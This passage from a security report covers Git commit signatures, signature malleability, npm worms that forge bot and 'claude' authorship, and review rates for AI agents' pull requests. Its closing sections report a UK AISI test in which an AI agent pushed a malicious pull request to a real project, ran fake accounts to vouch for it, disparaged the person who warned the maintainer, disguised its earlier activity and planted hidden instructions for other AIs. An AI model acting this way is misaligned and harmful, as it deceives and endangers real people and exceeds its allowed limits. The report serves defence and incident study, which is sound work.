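Those checks also depend on correct software. OSV's *GHSA-7rmh-48mx-2vwc* (May 2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, described a flaw in gitsign's verification command. An attacker without a signing key could reuse a trusted person's signature on a malformed commit, and gitsign would report a good signature even though Git used different files from the ones that person signed. The attacker first had to get the malformed commit past any checks on the server. OSV rated the flaw as medium severity, and version 0.16.0 fixed it. Version 0.15.0 fixed an earlier flaw, listed in releasealert.dev's *sigstore/gitsign*, that could cause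 automated checks to treat a failed verification as a success.

### Signed commits from GitHub's agent

In November 2025, GitHub's cloud agent could not sign commits, so GitHub automatically disabled it in projects that required signatures. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent as a bypass actor for rulesets* (2025) introduced a workaround that let administrators exempt the agent from selected rules while keeping those rules for people.

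The agent began signing its commits in April 2026, so it can now work in GitHub projects that require signatures. Projects that had exempted it from the signature rule no longer need the exemption and can remove it.

The change also makes impersonation easier to notice. Before April, the agent's real commits had no Verified label, so they looked much the same as commits by someone who had typed in Copilot's name and email address. Now a new commit in Copilot's name without that label is a reason to investigate.

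The agent's signature also covers the commit message, which contains the requester's name and a link to the session logs. Nobody can change the name or the link without invalidating the signature.

### Why a commit stays Verified after its key is revoked

GitHub checks a commit's signature when the commit arrives and stores the result permanently. A Verified commit keeps its label even if the developer later replaces or revokes the key or leaves the organization. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification is generally available* (2024) announced the change in December 2024. Before that, GitHub rechecked signatures whenever someone viewed them, which was slow, and an outage or a replaced key could make a Verified commit Unverified.

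Suppose a thief copies a maintainer's private key and uses it to sign and push a backdoor. A week later, the maintainer discovers the theft and removes the key from GitHub. GitHub will no longer mark new commits signed with that key as Verified, but the backdoor commit keeps its Verified label. GitHub's *Persistent commit signature verification now in public preview* acknowledges this and says organizations may need to manage the state of their keys themselves.

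The old system would also have handled this theft poorly. Removing the key could have taken the label off the backdoor, but also off every legitimate commit the maintainer had signed with that key, so readers would still have been unable to tell which commit was malicious.

The permanent record shows investigators when GitHub verified a commit, a time that a thief can't set the way they can set the date in the commit itself. If the maintainer knows the key was stolen on 1 March, investigators can review every commit that GitHub verified with it from that day on. If nobody knows the date of the theft, they may have to review everything the key ever signed. For commits from before the new system, GitHub creates the record the next time it checks the signature, so the recorded time may be years later than the push.

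### One commit, two hashes

A commit's hash depends on its signature, so writing the same signature in another valid form gives the commit a second hash. In July 2026, Ginesin showed that anyone can do this without the signer's private key.

The simplest case uses ECDSA, a common signature method based on points on a curve. A signature is a pair of numbers, (r, s). The checking program also has the signer's public key Q, a fixed point G, a fixed number n and a number h that it computes from the commit's text. It calculates a new point:

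P = (h/s)·G + (r/s)·Q

The division is modulo n, which means that numbers wrap around to 0 when they reach n, so n − s is the same as −s. Replacing s with n − s therefore changes the sign of both terms and reflects P across the horizontal axis. This leaves P's horizontal coordinate unchanged. The program accepts a signature if that coordinate matches r, so it accepts (r, n − s) as well.

A small example shows this. Take the curve y² = x³ + 2x + 2 modulo 17, with G = (5, 1) and n = 19. Let the public key be Q = (10, 6) and the number from the commit be h = 5. The signature (3, 13) gives P = (3, 1), and the program accepts the signature because its first number matches the first coordinate of P. Since 19 − 13 = 6, the other form is (3, 6). It gives P = (3, 16), so the program accepts it for the same reason. Real curves work the same way, but n is often 78 digits or longer.

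Suppose two copies of a commit have the same files, parent, names, dates and message, but one contains the signature (3, 13) and the other (3, 6). Git gives them different hashes. GitHub labels both Verified and stores a separate permanent record for each. Its comparison page treats them as different history and shows each branch as one commit ahead of the other.

Ginesin found ways to do the same for PGP signatures with other common key types, and for S/MIME, by changing the data around the signature value rather than the value itself. GitHub accepted all the altered signatures. Git's local check accepted the PGP ones, but a strict local check rejected the S/MIME one. Git's planned move to a stronger hash function won't help, because the two commits contain different data.

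This matters where a program identifies content only by its hash. If a security team blocks a malicious signed commit by its hash, an attacker who can push to the project could push the same commit under another hash. A hostile copy of a project could contain the second version, and a dependency list built from that copy would record an unfamiliar hash. Build and review records could also list identical code as two different versions.

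Despite the attack, a project that already specifies a dependency by its full original hash still gets the original commit. The attack is also harder if other commits follow the altered one. Each commit contains its parent's hash, so changing one commit's hash means rewriting all the commits after it, and their old signatures no longer match.

iter.ca's *Malleating Git commit signatures* replies that none of the proposed attacks has a meaningful effect in practice, since the attacker can't change the files or the message. The author considers the blocklist case the most realistic but still far-fetched. If a trusted person has signed one malicious commit, the greater danger is that they will sign another.

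That reply is largely convincing for compromised agents. An attacker who can make an agent sign commits can get a new hash just by changing the commit message, so the second form of the signature adds little, and blocking a commit by its hash alone was already a weak defence. Blocking its tree hash as well would catch an exact copy of the files, but the attacker could get around that by changing any file.

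Ginesin recommends that services convert signatures to one standard form before relying on the hash. For ECDSA, this can mean accepting only the smaller of the two possible values of s, as Bitcoin does. Ginesin reported the problem to Git in January 2026 and to GitHub in March, and neither had fixed it by July.

### How many developers sign

Three studies measured how common commit signatures are. In all three, GitHub's own key, alone or together with bots, produced most of the signatures.

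| Study | Sample | Commits with signatures | Signing by developers themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtgrave and colleagues | 25.9 million commits in 50,328 widely used projects, up to 2024 | 15.7% signed | 5.0% of commits, excluding those made on GitHub's website |
| Sharma and Kancherla | 869,437 commits in 60 popular repositories, April 2020 to December 2024 | 33.3% verified | 9.65% of commits, excluding GitHub's website and bots |
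| Mockus | 5.87 billion public commits, in a 2026 collection | 17.6% signed | 0.74% of author identities have a personal key |

Holtgrave and colleagues found that 95.4 percent of committers had never signed a commit with their own key. Their sample favours older projects, and old commits stay unsigned, so the totals understate recent signing. By their count, about half of the commits from 2023 had signatures.

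Nearly all of a project's verified commits can carry GitHub's signature rather than a developer's own. Sharma and Kancherla counted 2,784 verified commits in the database project Redis, but only one remained after they excluded those from GitHub's website and bots. With the same exclusions, 28.4 percent of commits in security projects were verified, compared with 2.6 percent in machine learning projects. The study covered only 15 projects in each field, so a few large projects could account for much of that gap.

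The newest figures come from *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026), which examined a collection of public code from across the internet. Half of the 62.6 million author identities had signed commits, all of them with a shared platform signature. GitHub's website key alone had signed commits for 30.4 million different author entries. *Scaling Author Identity Disambiguation to the World of Code* (2026) concludes that most signed authorship shows an action on a website rather than a developer's personal signature.

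Mockus counted a key as personal if it had signed for no more than 50 authors, so some of these personal keys may belong to teams. Developers also have trouble managing their keys over time, according to *Analysis of Commit Signing on Github*. Sharma and Kancherla suggest that setup is too complicated and that developers forget to create keys when they change computers, but they did not interview developers to check this.

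These habits limit what a maintainer can infer from a missing signature. Holtgrave and colleagues found that 2.0 percent of committers sign all their commits. If an unsigned commit appears under the name of one of these committers, a maintainer has good reason to ask whether that person made it, but unsigned commits are normal for almost everyone else.

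## How malicious commits come to carry trusted names and valid signatures

An attacker can put a trusted name on a malicious commit by typing the name, signing with the real person's key, or using a stolen token to get GitHub to sign the commit. A rule that requires signatures stops only the first method, and only when the commit is unsigned. The other two methods produce valid signatures, so the commit passes.

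### A typed name and no signature

On the night of 3 June 2026, someone pushed the same malicious commit to five open-source projects that Ionut-Cristian Florescu maintains, within 49 seconds. The commits listed github-actions, GitHub's own automation, as their author, and their message described a routine dependency update. They added a credential-stealing program and settings files to start it. Two days later, an attacker added the same kinds of files to Microsoft's Durable Task. *The Bot That Never Was* (Florescu, 2026) attributes the attack on the five projects to Miasma, the malware also used against Durable Task.

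Florescu recognized the forgery because GitHub's public data showed that the commit was unsigned. He reasoned that GitHub would have signed a commit its automation had made, so someone must have made this one elsewhere and pushed it with a stolen credential. GitHub had suspended his account, but he could still check the commit because anyone can look up a public commit's signature status.

A missing signature is weaker evidence than Florescu suggests. GitHub signs a bot's commit only if the request contains no custom author information, and many workflows use ordinary Git and set the bot's name themselves. ramimac.me's *GitHub Commit Autopsy* includes automated commits among those that often lack a signature for innocent reasons. But Florescu also checked his only workflow and found that its token had read-only access to the repository's contents, so his own automation couldn't have pushed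 the commits.

The attacker also chose a poor disguise. An unsigned commit in Florescu's name would have looked normal, because he doesn't sign the commits he makes on his own computer.

The projects' npm tokens had expired, and the attacker published no packages. On 6 June, Florescu still didn't know where the attacker had obtained the credential. If the projects had required signatures on the affected branches, GitHub would have rejected all five commits, but Florescu would have had to start signing his own commits.

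Such a rule protects only the branches it covers. ramimac.me describes an unsigned commit in the name of Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the software company Vercel, that appears at the web address of actions/checkout, GitHub's official workflow step for downloading a project's code. GitHub shares stored commits between a project and its forks, which are copies under other accounts, so a commit in a fork can also appear at the original project's address. The project never merged this commit into any of its branches, so a signature rule on those branches wouldn't have applied.

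### A real key in the wrong hands

An attacker who copies a developer's private signing key can use any computer to make commits that GitHub marks as Verified, but still needs a way to get them into the project. GitHub lets developers sign commits with the same SSH key they use to log in, so one stolen file may let the attacker both sign a commit and push it.

An attacker who controls an agent on the developer's machine can get commits signed without copying the developer's key if Git is set to sign automatically. Claude Code, for example, runs the developer's own installation of Git, as DeployHQ's *Claude Code Git & Source Control* explains, so the same signing settings apply to its commits.

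The commit message may show that an agent was involved. According to SSW, a software consultancy, Claude Code by default adds a line naming Claude as a co-author, with an Anthropic email address. Developers can turn this off, as VelvetShark's *TIL* explains. Anyone can also type such a line, because a co-author credit is text at the end of the message (GitHub, *Commit together with co-authors*), and signing the commit doesn't show that the text is true.

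### A stolen token and GitHub's own signature

A thief with a suitable token needs no signing key, because GitHub signs the commits that programs create through the interface described in the previous section. In August 2026, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) got Verified badges this way.

The worm began with keyv, a JavaScript library for storing data, and cacheable, a related family of packages by the same maintainer. Few developers choose these packages themselves, but ESLint, a popular tool that checks JavaScript code, depends on two packages in the cacheable family. Those two and keyv each had about 150 million downloads a week.

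On 4 August, an attacker used the maintainer's GitHub account to add malware to the projects. Datadog Security Labs reconstructed the sequence from public records in *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Signature on the commits |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | A commit adds the malware to a copy of keyv's code | None |
| 09:03 | The maintainer's account opens a pull request | No new commit |
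| 09:04 | Five commits by github-actions[bot] add settings files that start the malware when someone opens the project | GitHub's |
| 09:08 | A comment from the maintainer's account warns people not to merge or publish | No new commit |
| By 09:18 | A commit puts the malware on keyv's main branch | None |
| 09:35 | Keyv's own release workflow publishes version 6.0.0 with the malware | No new commit |
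| 10:06 to 10:28 | The attacker does the same to cacheable and a third project, ecto, and their workflows publish ten more packages | None |

GitHub's signature on the five bot commits was genuine. Datadog Security Labs found that this part of the malware uses credentials from a CI workflow, where the token belongs to GitHub's automation. GitHub received a valid token, created the commits under the automation's name and signed them, as it would for any legitimate workflow. The 09:02 commit included a test that ran the malware, so the project's automated tests may have exposed the token to it once the pull request was open.

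The commits that led to the malicious packages had no signature, but *ChainDrop npm Worm* (Likhith, 2026) reports that they carried the maintainer's name and email address. The attacker used a typed name and a platform signature within minutes of each other in the same project.

Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, and Cycode (2026), another security company, both write that the malware reached the main branch at 09:02. Datadog, using public records of pushes, puts it at least 12 minutes later. The earlier time probably comes from the timestamp recorded in the commit, which can differ from the time of the push.

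The published packages also came with valid provenance attestations, signed statements of which source and build process produced them. The attestations were accurate, because the projects' own workflows had built the packages from source that already contained the malware.

### How far the worm spread

When someone installed an infected package, the malware searched the machine for credentials and used any npm tokens it found to publish infected versions of that person's packages. The first infected package from an unrelated owner appeared three minutes after keyv 6.0.0. By early afternoon the worm had reached packages from Deliveroo, Qlik, Picsart and ServiceTitan.

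Most counts of affected packages are close to 444. Likhith counted 444 packages and 2,212 malicious versions, and OpenSourceMalware's *New npm Worm Hits 400+ Packages Including Keyv, Cachable* reports at least 444 packages. According to the security company Penligent, a list from the cloud security company Wiz had 444 lines, and a tracker run by Socket, which monitors open-source packages, showed 452. *The Worm That Signed Its Commits "Claude"* (Aguirre, 2026) gives 434 packages and 1,381 versions.

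Aikido, another security company, reported an outlying count of at least 868 packages, according to Cyber Security News' *Keyv npm Package with 127M Weekly Downloads Compromised in Shai-Hulud Attack* (2026). That is exactly twice Aguirre's figure for the same 1,381 versions, so someone may have counted each package twice. The Hacker News' *Keyv-Linked npm Worm Poisons Hundreds of Packages* (2026) reported that the security company SafeDep had itself verified 353 malicious versions of 79 packages. The article added that nobody could reproduce the larger totals from a complete public list at the time.

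Download figures are a poor measure of how many computers the malware reached. Aguirre writes that npm kept offering version 5.6.0 of keyv by default, so an ordinary installation never fetched the malicious 6.0.0. Likhith writes that the attacker changed the release script to make 6.0.0 the default and that npm went back to 5.6.0 at about 11:15. These accounts conflict, and keyv's share of the damage depends heavily on whether 6.0.0 was ever the default.

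StepSecurity searched about 44,000 public workflow runs from an eight-hour period and found 15 that connected to the attacker's server. Five were its own experiments, and the other ten were tests at Backstage, an open-source project for building developer portals. Those tests install the newest version of every dependency, so the project's list of pinned versions didn't protect them. The jobs held no long-lived secrets, and StepSecurity found no evidence that Backstage lost any credentials.

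The sources also disagree about which account the attacker took over first. OpenSourceMalware and Aguirre name the maintainer's npm account, while Likhith, Wiz and Aikido name the GitHub account. Likhith has the better evidence, because npm's records show that the projects' GitHub workflows published the first malicious packages without a stored npm token.

### Did the worm sign as "claude"?

Aguirre, who works for the security company Safety, considers the commit author's name the most important detail of the attack. The worm's commit-creating code contains the name "claude" and a matching GitHub address. Aguirre concludes that the worm's commits carry an AI assistant's name and a Verified badge. Likhith also reports that the worm commits as "claude" through GitHub's interface.

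According to GitHub's documentation, one of its interfaces for creating commits always names the token's owner as the author, and GitHub says it will not add an option to choose another name. A program that needs to choose the name has to use a different interface, where GitHub doesn't sign a bot's commits if they contain custom author information.

Datadog's timeline fits the documentation. It attributes the signed commits in keyv to github-actions[bot], although one of the branches that received them had Claude in its name. Wiz's *keyv and cacheable npm Package Hijacked in Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the malicious settings files but mentions neither an author called "claude" nor a signature. The findings of Aikido and Socket that other sources relay don't settle the question either, because they concern the number of packages, the choice of branches and a program that the malware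 leaves behind.

The name may be left over from older code. Wiz traced the malware to Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm whose creators had released its source code. Expel's *Mini Shai Hulud* lists the same "claude" address as an author of unauthorized commits in that earlier campaign. Aguirre cautions that text found inside a program doesn't show what the program did when it ran.

The worm contained the name "claude" and produced Verified commits, but the Verified commits that Datadog documented carried the name of GitHub's automation. A maintainer who searched keyv's history only for "claude" would have missed those commits.

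### Why attackers borrow the names of agents

Another worm, IronWorm, did name "claude" as the author of its commits when it added itself to a project's build files. The security company JFrog described it on 4 June 2026, after it had spread through 37 npm packages from one compromised account. Phoenix Security's *IronWorm (No CVE)* reports that the attacker pushed 57 backdated commits to projects in nine GitHub organizations. The real total may be higher, because the compromised account also made about 4,500 contributions to private projects that month. IronWorm also had a routine for replacing CI workflows under the names of Dependabot and other bots, but JFrog never saw that routine run.

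IronWorm copied the date of each project's latest genuine commit, which made some of its commits look up to 13 years old. In a neglected project, this produced a commit attributed to "claude" and dated years before Claude existed. A maintainer can search for such impossible dates, but a commit with a recent date would have looked ordinary.

Agents and bots constantly make small changes to settings, tests and build files, so a malicious change to those files doesn't stand out. getcommit.dev's *IronWorm Commits as "claude." It Steals Your Anthropic and OpenAI Keys* (2026) reports that IronWorm's commit messages described chores such as fixing code-style warnings. It argues that a reviewer who sees "claude" may assume a coding assistant is doing its job. Aguirre believes that many developers stopped reading agents' commits closely months ago. Both claims are plausible, but they are malware analysts'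 impressions rather than measurements of how reviewers behave.

When a suspicious commit names "claude" as its author, a maintainer also has no specific person to ask about it, as they would if it named a colleague. Any developer on the project might have started the session, and each may assume that someone else did.

The keyv worm wrote to as many as 50 branches in a project but skipped those belonging to Dependabot and Copilot. Aguirre suggests that the attacker wanted branches that people merge, rather than ones where bots' commits are expected and soon discarded. Another, simpler reason may be that files on a short-lived branch soon disappear.

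Even an agent's genuine name and signature on a commit don't show who instructed the agent. Copilot's cloud agent names the person who assigned the task in its commit messages, but that person may only have given it an issue that a stranger wrote.

### Why signing is still worthwhile

To produce a valid signature in a particular person's name, an attacker needs that person's key, token or login, or a flaw in the signing service. A project that requires signatures therefore blocks attackers who can push commits but cannot sign them. OpenZiti, an open-source networking project, recommends this rule to protect against people who impersonate bots.

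The rule might have slowed the keyv attack. It would have blocked the unsigned commits that put the malware on the main branch, and the attacker would have had to recreate them through GitHub's interface. The malware could already do this with a workflow's token, and the attacker might also have been able to switch the rule off, depending on their permissions. But the first malicious package came only 33 minutes after the first malicious commit, and someone had posted a warning six minutes in, so even a short delay might have given the maintainer time to act.

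Signatures also narrow the search for the stolen credential. In keyv, GitHub had signed the bot commits, which pointed to a workflow's token. The commits in the maintainer's name were unsigned, which pointed to a credential that could push from outside, so investigators had to deal with both credentials. Anyone can tell GitHub's signature from a developer's by checking it against the public key that GitHub publishes for commits made on its website.

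Revoking a stolen token as soon as investigators identify it, as they normally would, could have made things worse on machines infected by the keyv worm. The malware can install a program that checks every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still works and runs a command from the attacker when it stops working. Aguirre advises removing that program before revoking any tokens. Wiz found that the attacker chooses which machines get the program, so some infected machines may not have it.

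Aguirre recommends reading the badge on a commit like the worm's as proof that GitHub's interface created the commit, not that a person intended the change. The table shows what a reader can conclude from five versions of the 29 February fix. These conclusions apply when GitHub recognizes the person's key and the thief creates the commit through GitHub's signing interface.

| Who makes the commit | Who signs it | Badge | What a reader may conclude |
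|---|---|---|---|
| A person with a key | The person | Verified | Someone able to use this person's key signed exactly this commit |
| An agent using that person's key | The agent, with the person's key | Verified | The same as above. The signature doesn't show whether the person knew about the commit |
| A cloud agent | GitHub, on the agent's behalf | Verified | The agent's account made the commit. The signature doesn't show whose text the agent followed |
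| A thief with a token | GitHub, on behalf of the token's owner | Verified | Someone with a valid token asked GitHub to make the commit. That may not have been the owner |
| An impostor with no key | Nobody | None, or Unverified if the person named uses vigilant mode | Nothing about who made the commit. It is suspicious if the person named always signs |

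## What human reviewers catch and what they miss

Even when a change has a valid signature, a reviewer has to judge what the code does. In July 2026, an open-source maintainer refused malware that an AI agent had submitted and promoted from a second account. But many changes by coding agents enter projects without recorded review, and some backdoors depend on files that reviewers don't see.

### What the pull request page shows

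A reviewer normally works from the pull request's page, which shows the changed lines with a little surrounding code, the author's description, the automated test results and the account that opened the pull request. For the date library's 29 February fix, the reviewer would see one corrected condition, one new test, a sentence explaining both and a green check mark.

A dishonest author can write a misleading pull request description, and an attacker with a stolen token can open a pull request under a trusted name. Tests cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test.

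The changed lines are better evidence, but their effect can depend on code that the page doesn't show. Suppose another file in the date library relied on the old, faulty condition to reject certain malformed dates. The fix would look correct and still let those dates through. To notice, the reviewer would have to know about the other file or search for everything that uses the condition. A program's behaviour can also depend on other packages, on settings, and on data files that people can't read as text.

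When a change also alters the CI workflow that runs its tests, a passing result is no longer independent evidence, because the change itself affects whether the tests pass. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026) call this circular verification in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*.

Part of the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of data-compression tools found on most Linux systems, was present only in the release files, so reviewers could not have found that part by reading the changes in the project's repository. The attacker had contributed to the project for years and earned its maintainer's trust. In March 2024, a developer discovered the backdoor by chance while investigating why logins had become slow.

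### How often anyone comments on an agent's change

Soualhi and Suleiman examined 26,999 merged pull requests in projects with more than 100 stars. All were opened in June and July 2025, before most of the recent growth in agents' work. The AIDev collection supplied 21,855, all by agents. The MOSAIC-3M collection supplied 2,570 by agents and 2,574 by people, so only this collection allows a comparison with human work.

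A merge counted as silent if nobody except the author had commented on or reviewed the pull request, not counting bot comments. In AIDev, 79.3 percent of the agents' pull requests merged silently, as did 49.0 percent of those in MOSAIC-3M.

Much of the difference comes from one agent, OpenAI's Codex, which wrote 77 percent of the pull requests in AIDev and accounts for 90 percent of the silent merges there. Without Codex, the silent share in AIDev falls to about 35 percent. Codex works under the developer's own account, so even the developer's careful review comments on its code are counted as the author's own. The same comments on work from Copilot, which has a separate account, would probably count as outside review.

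A maintainer can read every line of a change and merge it without commenting, or approve it with one click without reading it. These figures measure whether anyone left a trace of reviewing a change, but they don't show how often a careful reader would notice a planted defect.

### Changes to code and deployment files together

The study mainly examined pull requests that change both a program's code and its deployment infrastructure, the files that control how a project tests, packages and runs the program. About 4.5 percent of the agents' pull requests in each collection changed both. More than 70 percent of these mixed pull requests changed files for CI or deployment workflows, which may have access to secrets.

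Mixed changes tend to touch more files, and size alone may affect how a change is treated. The researchers therefore paired each mixed change with one that touched application code but no infrastructure. Both changes came from the same agent, affected the same kind of component and belonged to projects in similar programming languages, and either both changed tests or neither did. Among the changes that met these conditions, the researchers chose the one with the closest number of application files. They dropped any mixed change that had no close match.

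This produced 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M. The researchers used the same method to make 79 pairs from changes by people.

| Who opened the pull requests | Formally reviewed, code only | Formally reviewed, mixed | Silent merge, code only | Silent merge, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (MOSAIC-3M) | 72.2% | 73.4% | 21.5% | 19.0% |
| Agents (MOSAIC-3M) | 52.5% | 36.2% | 42.5% | 56.2% |
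| Agents (AIDev) | 47.5% | 53.1% | 47.2% | 43.1% |

Between 43.1 and 56.2 percent of the agents' mixed changes merged silently, compared with 19.0 percent of the people's. Half of the agents' silent merges took about half an hour or less. When someone stepped in, the median time to merge was 49.8 hours in AIDev and 15.6 hours in MOSAIC-3M.

Results from the two collections differ on whether infrastructure files make reviewers more careful. In AIDev, agents' mixed changes were merged silently slightly less often than the changes they were paired with. In MOSAIC-3M, they were merged silently more often (45 silent merges against 34 among 80 pairs), but that difference could be chance (p = 0.052). The study therefore gives little reason to think that reviewers are especially likely to miss infrastructure changes.

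The gap between agents and people is larger, but the comparison behind it is less strict. The researchers matched agents' changes with other changes by the same agent, and people's changes with other people's, but did not match agents' changes with similar changes by people. They did check that the changes in the two MOSAIC-3M groups were similar in size, and the code-only changes in both groups had a median of four application files.

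Reading any of these differences as cause and effect also requires assuming that, once the pairs agree on everything the researchers matched, nothing else that affects review differs between them. Statisticians call this assumption conditional exchangeability. Soualhi and Suleiman acknowledge several things they couldn't observe, such as whether a change fixed a bug or added a feature, how the developer had instructed the agent, and what people had discussed in private. A maintainer who agreed to a change in a video call has little reason to comment on it again.

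In AIDev, comparing the overall medians overstates how much longer mixed changes typically take to merge. The median mixed change took 16.6 hours and the median code-only change 3.5 hours, a difference of about 13 hours, but the median difference within a pair was only 50 minutes. A minority of mixed changes took a very long time, probably because they ran into trouble with CI workflows, while many others merged about as fast as the code-only changes they were paired with.

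### When the contributor is an outsider

Silent merges might be harmless if most of them were project owners accepting their own agents' work. To test this, Soualhi and Suleiman looked at 2,232 merged pull requests in MOSAIC-3M from contributors with no formal association with the project. They assumed these contributors had no write access, so someone else, or an automatic rule, must have accepted each change.

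Reviewers had left a record on 82.7 percent of the people's pull requests in this group and 63.6 percent of the agents'. The researchers express the gap as a 63.7 percent reduction in the odds of review. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

- People: 82.7 ÷ 17.3 = 4.78
- Agents: 63.6 ÷ 36.4 = 1.75
- Ratio: 1.75 ÷ 4.78 = 0.37

The raw percentages give odds of review about 63 percent lower. The researchers then adjusted for the size of the change, its tests and the project's popularity, and the result hardly moved. The 63.7 percent figure is the drop in the odds of review, not in the number of reviews. The review rate was 19 percentage points lower, a drop of about 23 percent.

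This comparison used no matched pairs and covered every kind of change, including those that touched no infrastructure. It also didn't adjust for the contributor's history with the project. Maintainers may approve a change with little scrutiny when they have accepted the contributor's work for years, whether or not that person now uses an agent. But some people in the human group may have used AI without saying so, which the researchers point out would make the true gap larger than the one they measured.

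A more serious problem is that the study includes only merged pull requests, so it leaves out reviews that ended in rejection. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* cites a comparison by Watanabe and colleagues in which projects accepted 83.8 percent of pull requests written with Claude Code and 91.0 percent of those written by people. If reviewers generally reject more of the agents' work, leaving out the rejected changes makes that work look less closely reviewed than it was. This could explain part of the gap, but the study gives no way to estimate how much.

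### When the change mentions security

*Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, from January 2026, seems to suggest the opposite. Its researchers found 1,293 security-related pull requests in their collection of agent pull requests by searching titles and descriptions for security terms and checking the results by hand. Projects merged these less often than the agents' other pull requests and took longer to review them. The researchers take this as a sign that people examine security work more closely.

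Both findings can be true, because reviewers may pass over most of what agents submit and still slow down when a title mentions passwords or encryption. But longer review times are only indirect evidence of closer review, since a pull request can wait for days before anyone opens it. Rejection was also more strongly associated with long, complicated changes than with any particular security topic.

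This extra caution offers little protection against a deliberate backdoor, because it applies to changes that their authors describe as security work, and an attacker has no reason to describe a backdoor that way. The malicious commits attributed to GitHub's automation and to "claude" in 2026 were described as routine maintenance.

### An AI agent submits malware

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, discovered that an agent in one of its tests had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. No attacker controlled the agent and nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but the project's maintainer received the kind of pull request an attacker might have sent.

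UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which the institute tested how well seven AI models could attack computer networks. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network, and the runs compared an existing network with a new one. The institute ran the agents on isolated virtual machines but deliberately gave them internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block dangerous hacking, a configuration unavailable to the public.

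In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations outside the test.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and all 19 took place between 25 and 28 July.

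That agent looked for a way into the simulated network through software it supposed someone there might use. It researched the people behind a public GitHub project, created several fake identities and opened a pull request containing malicious code. It also sent messages and files to real people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code, and it left hidden instructions where other AI systems might read them.

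Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer of the myNetwork project that a pull request contained a dropper, a program that installs other malware. SC Media reported this in *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters.

The agent publicly called the warning unfair, according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026). It changed its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and used a second account to vouch for the code and discredit Demir. It also considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused the change. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the attempt lasted 34 hours.

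The institute learned of all this because, on the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team found the malicious pull request, stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been monitoring the agents' actions as they happened. The institute later worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It found no evidence of real-world harm.

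### Who stopped it, and how narrowly

The institute credits a human maintainer with catching the malicious code, while SC Media gives the student a larger part. Both accounts can be true, but the difference matters to other projects. Ordinary review worked if the maintainer had already recognized the pull request as malicious, but if the maintainer acted only because of Demir's warning, the project was lucky that a capable stranger was reading its pull requests. The institute also mentions a member of the public who suspected the code and opened it safely in an isolated environment.

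UK AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow. The outcome depended on people being alert, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

The fake accounts failed in this case, but other maintainers may face the same tactic. A comment from a second account looks like an independent opinion, which a maintainer with no other reviewers may welcome. The xz Utils attacker spent years earning a real maintainer's trust, while the Mythos 5 agent tried to fake support in less than two days. An agent can run several accounts at once and answer every objection at length, while a volunteer maintainer has only their spare time to respond.

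One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents working on the same test and explaining how to use the accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used them. Accounts that a maintainer thinks are unrelated may therefore belong to agents working towards the same goal, even if no person is coordinating them.

The incident was the third of its kind to become public in three weeks, after OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests. The Record notes that those models exploited technical weaknesses, while the agent in this incident relied mainly on deceiving people.

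### Why the agent did it

According to the institute, the agent was trying to finish its task. In some runs, a setup mistake gave the agent the impression that it could not succeed within the intended limits. That mistake is only part of the explanation, because agents also acted this way in runs where they had all the necessary instructions. The institute had not told them to avoid contact with people outside the test because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told.

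It was less clear whether the agent had treated the maintainer as a real person. The model called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. In August, the institute called the evidence mixed and said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real. Anthropic said at the time that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

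On 23 October, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis. They had exchanged findings, and a few researchers on each side had read the complete transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the agents' actions affected real people and organizations in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's behaviour severe.

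In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation for the institute's analysis. They used the fact that, during long tasks, software routinely replaces an agent's record of its work with a summary once the record grows too long for the model to process. The agent then continues from the summary.

The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its malicious change. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. From each version, they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer. Another AI system simulated the internet, so the model could not reach anyone real.

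With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the limits of the test. With all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run ended with an attempt to deliver malware.

They then added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, but Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. Information that the maintainer was real had not stopped any attacks, whereas the explicit instruction stopped most of them.

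### What the model believed

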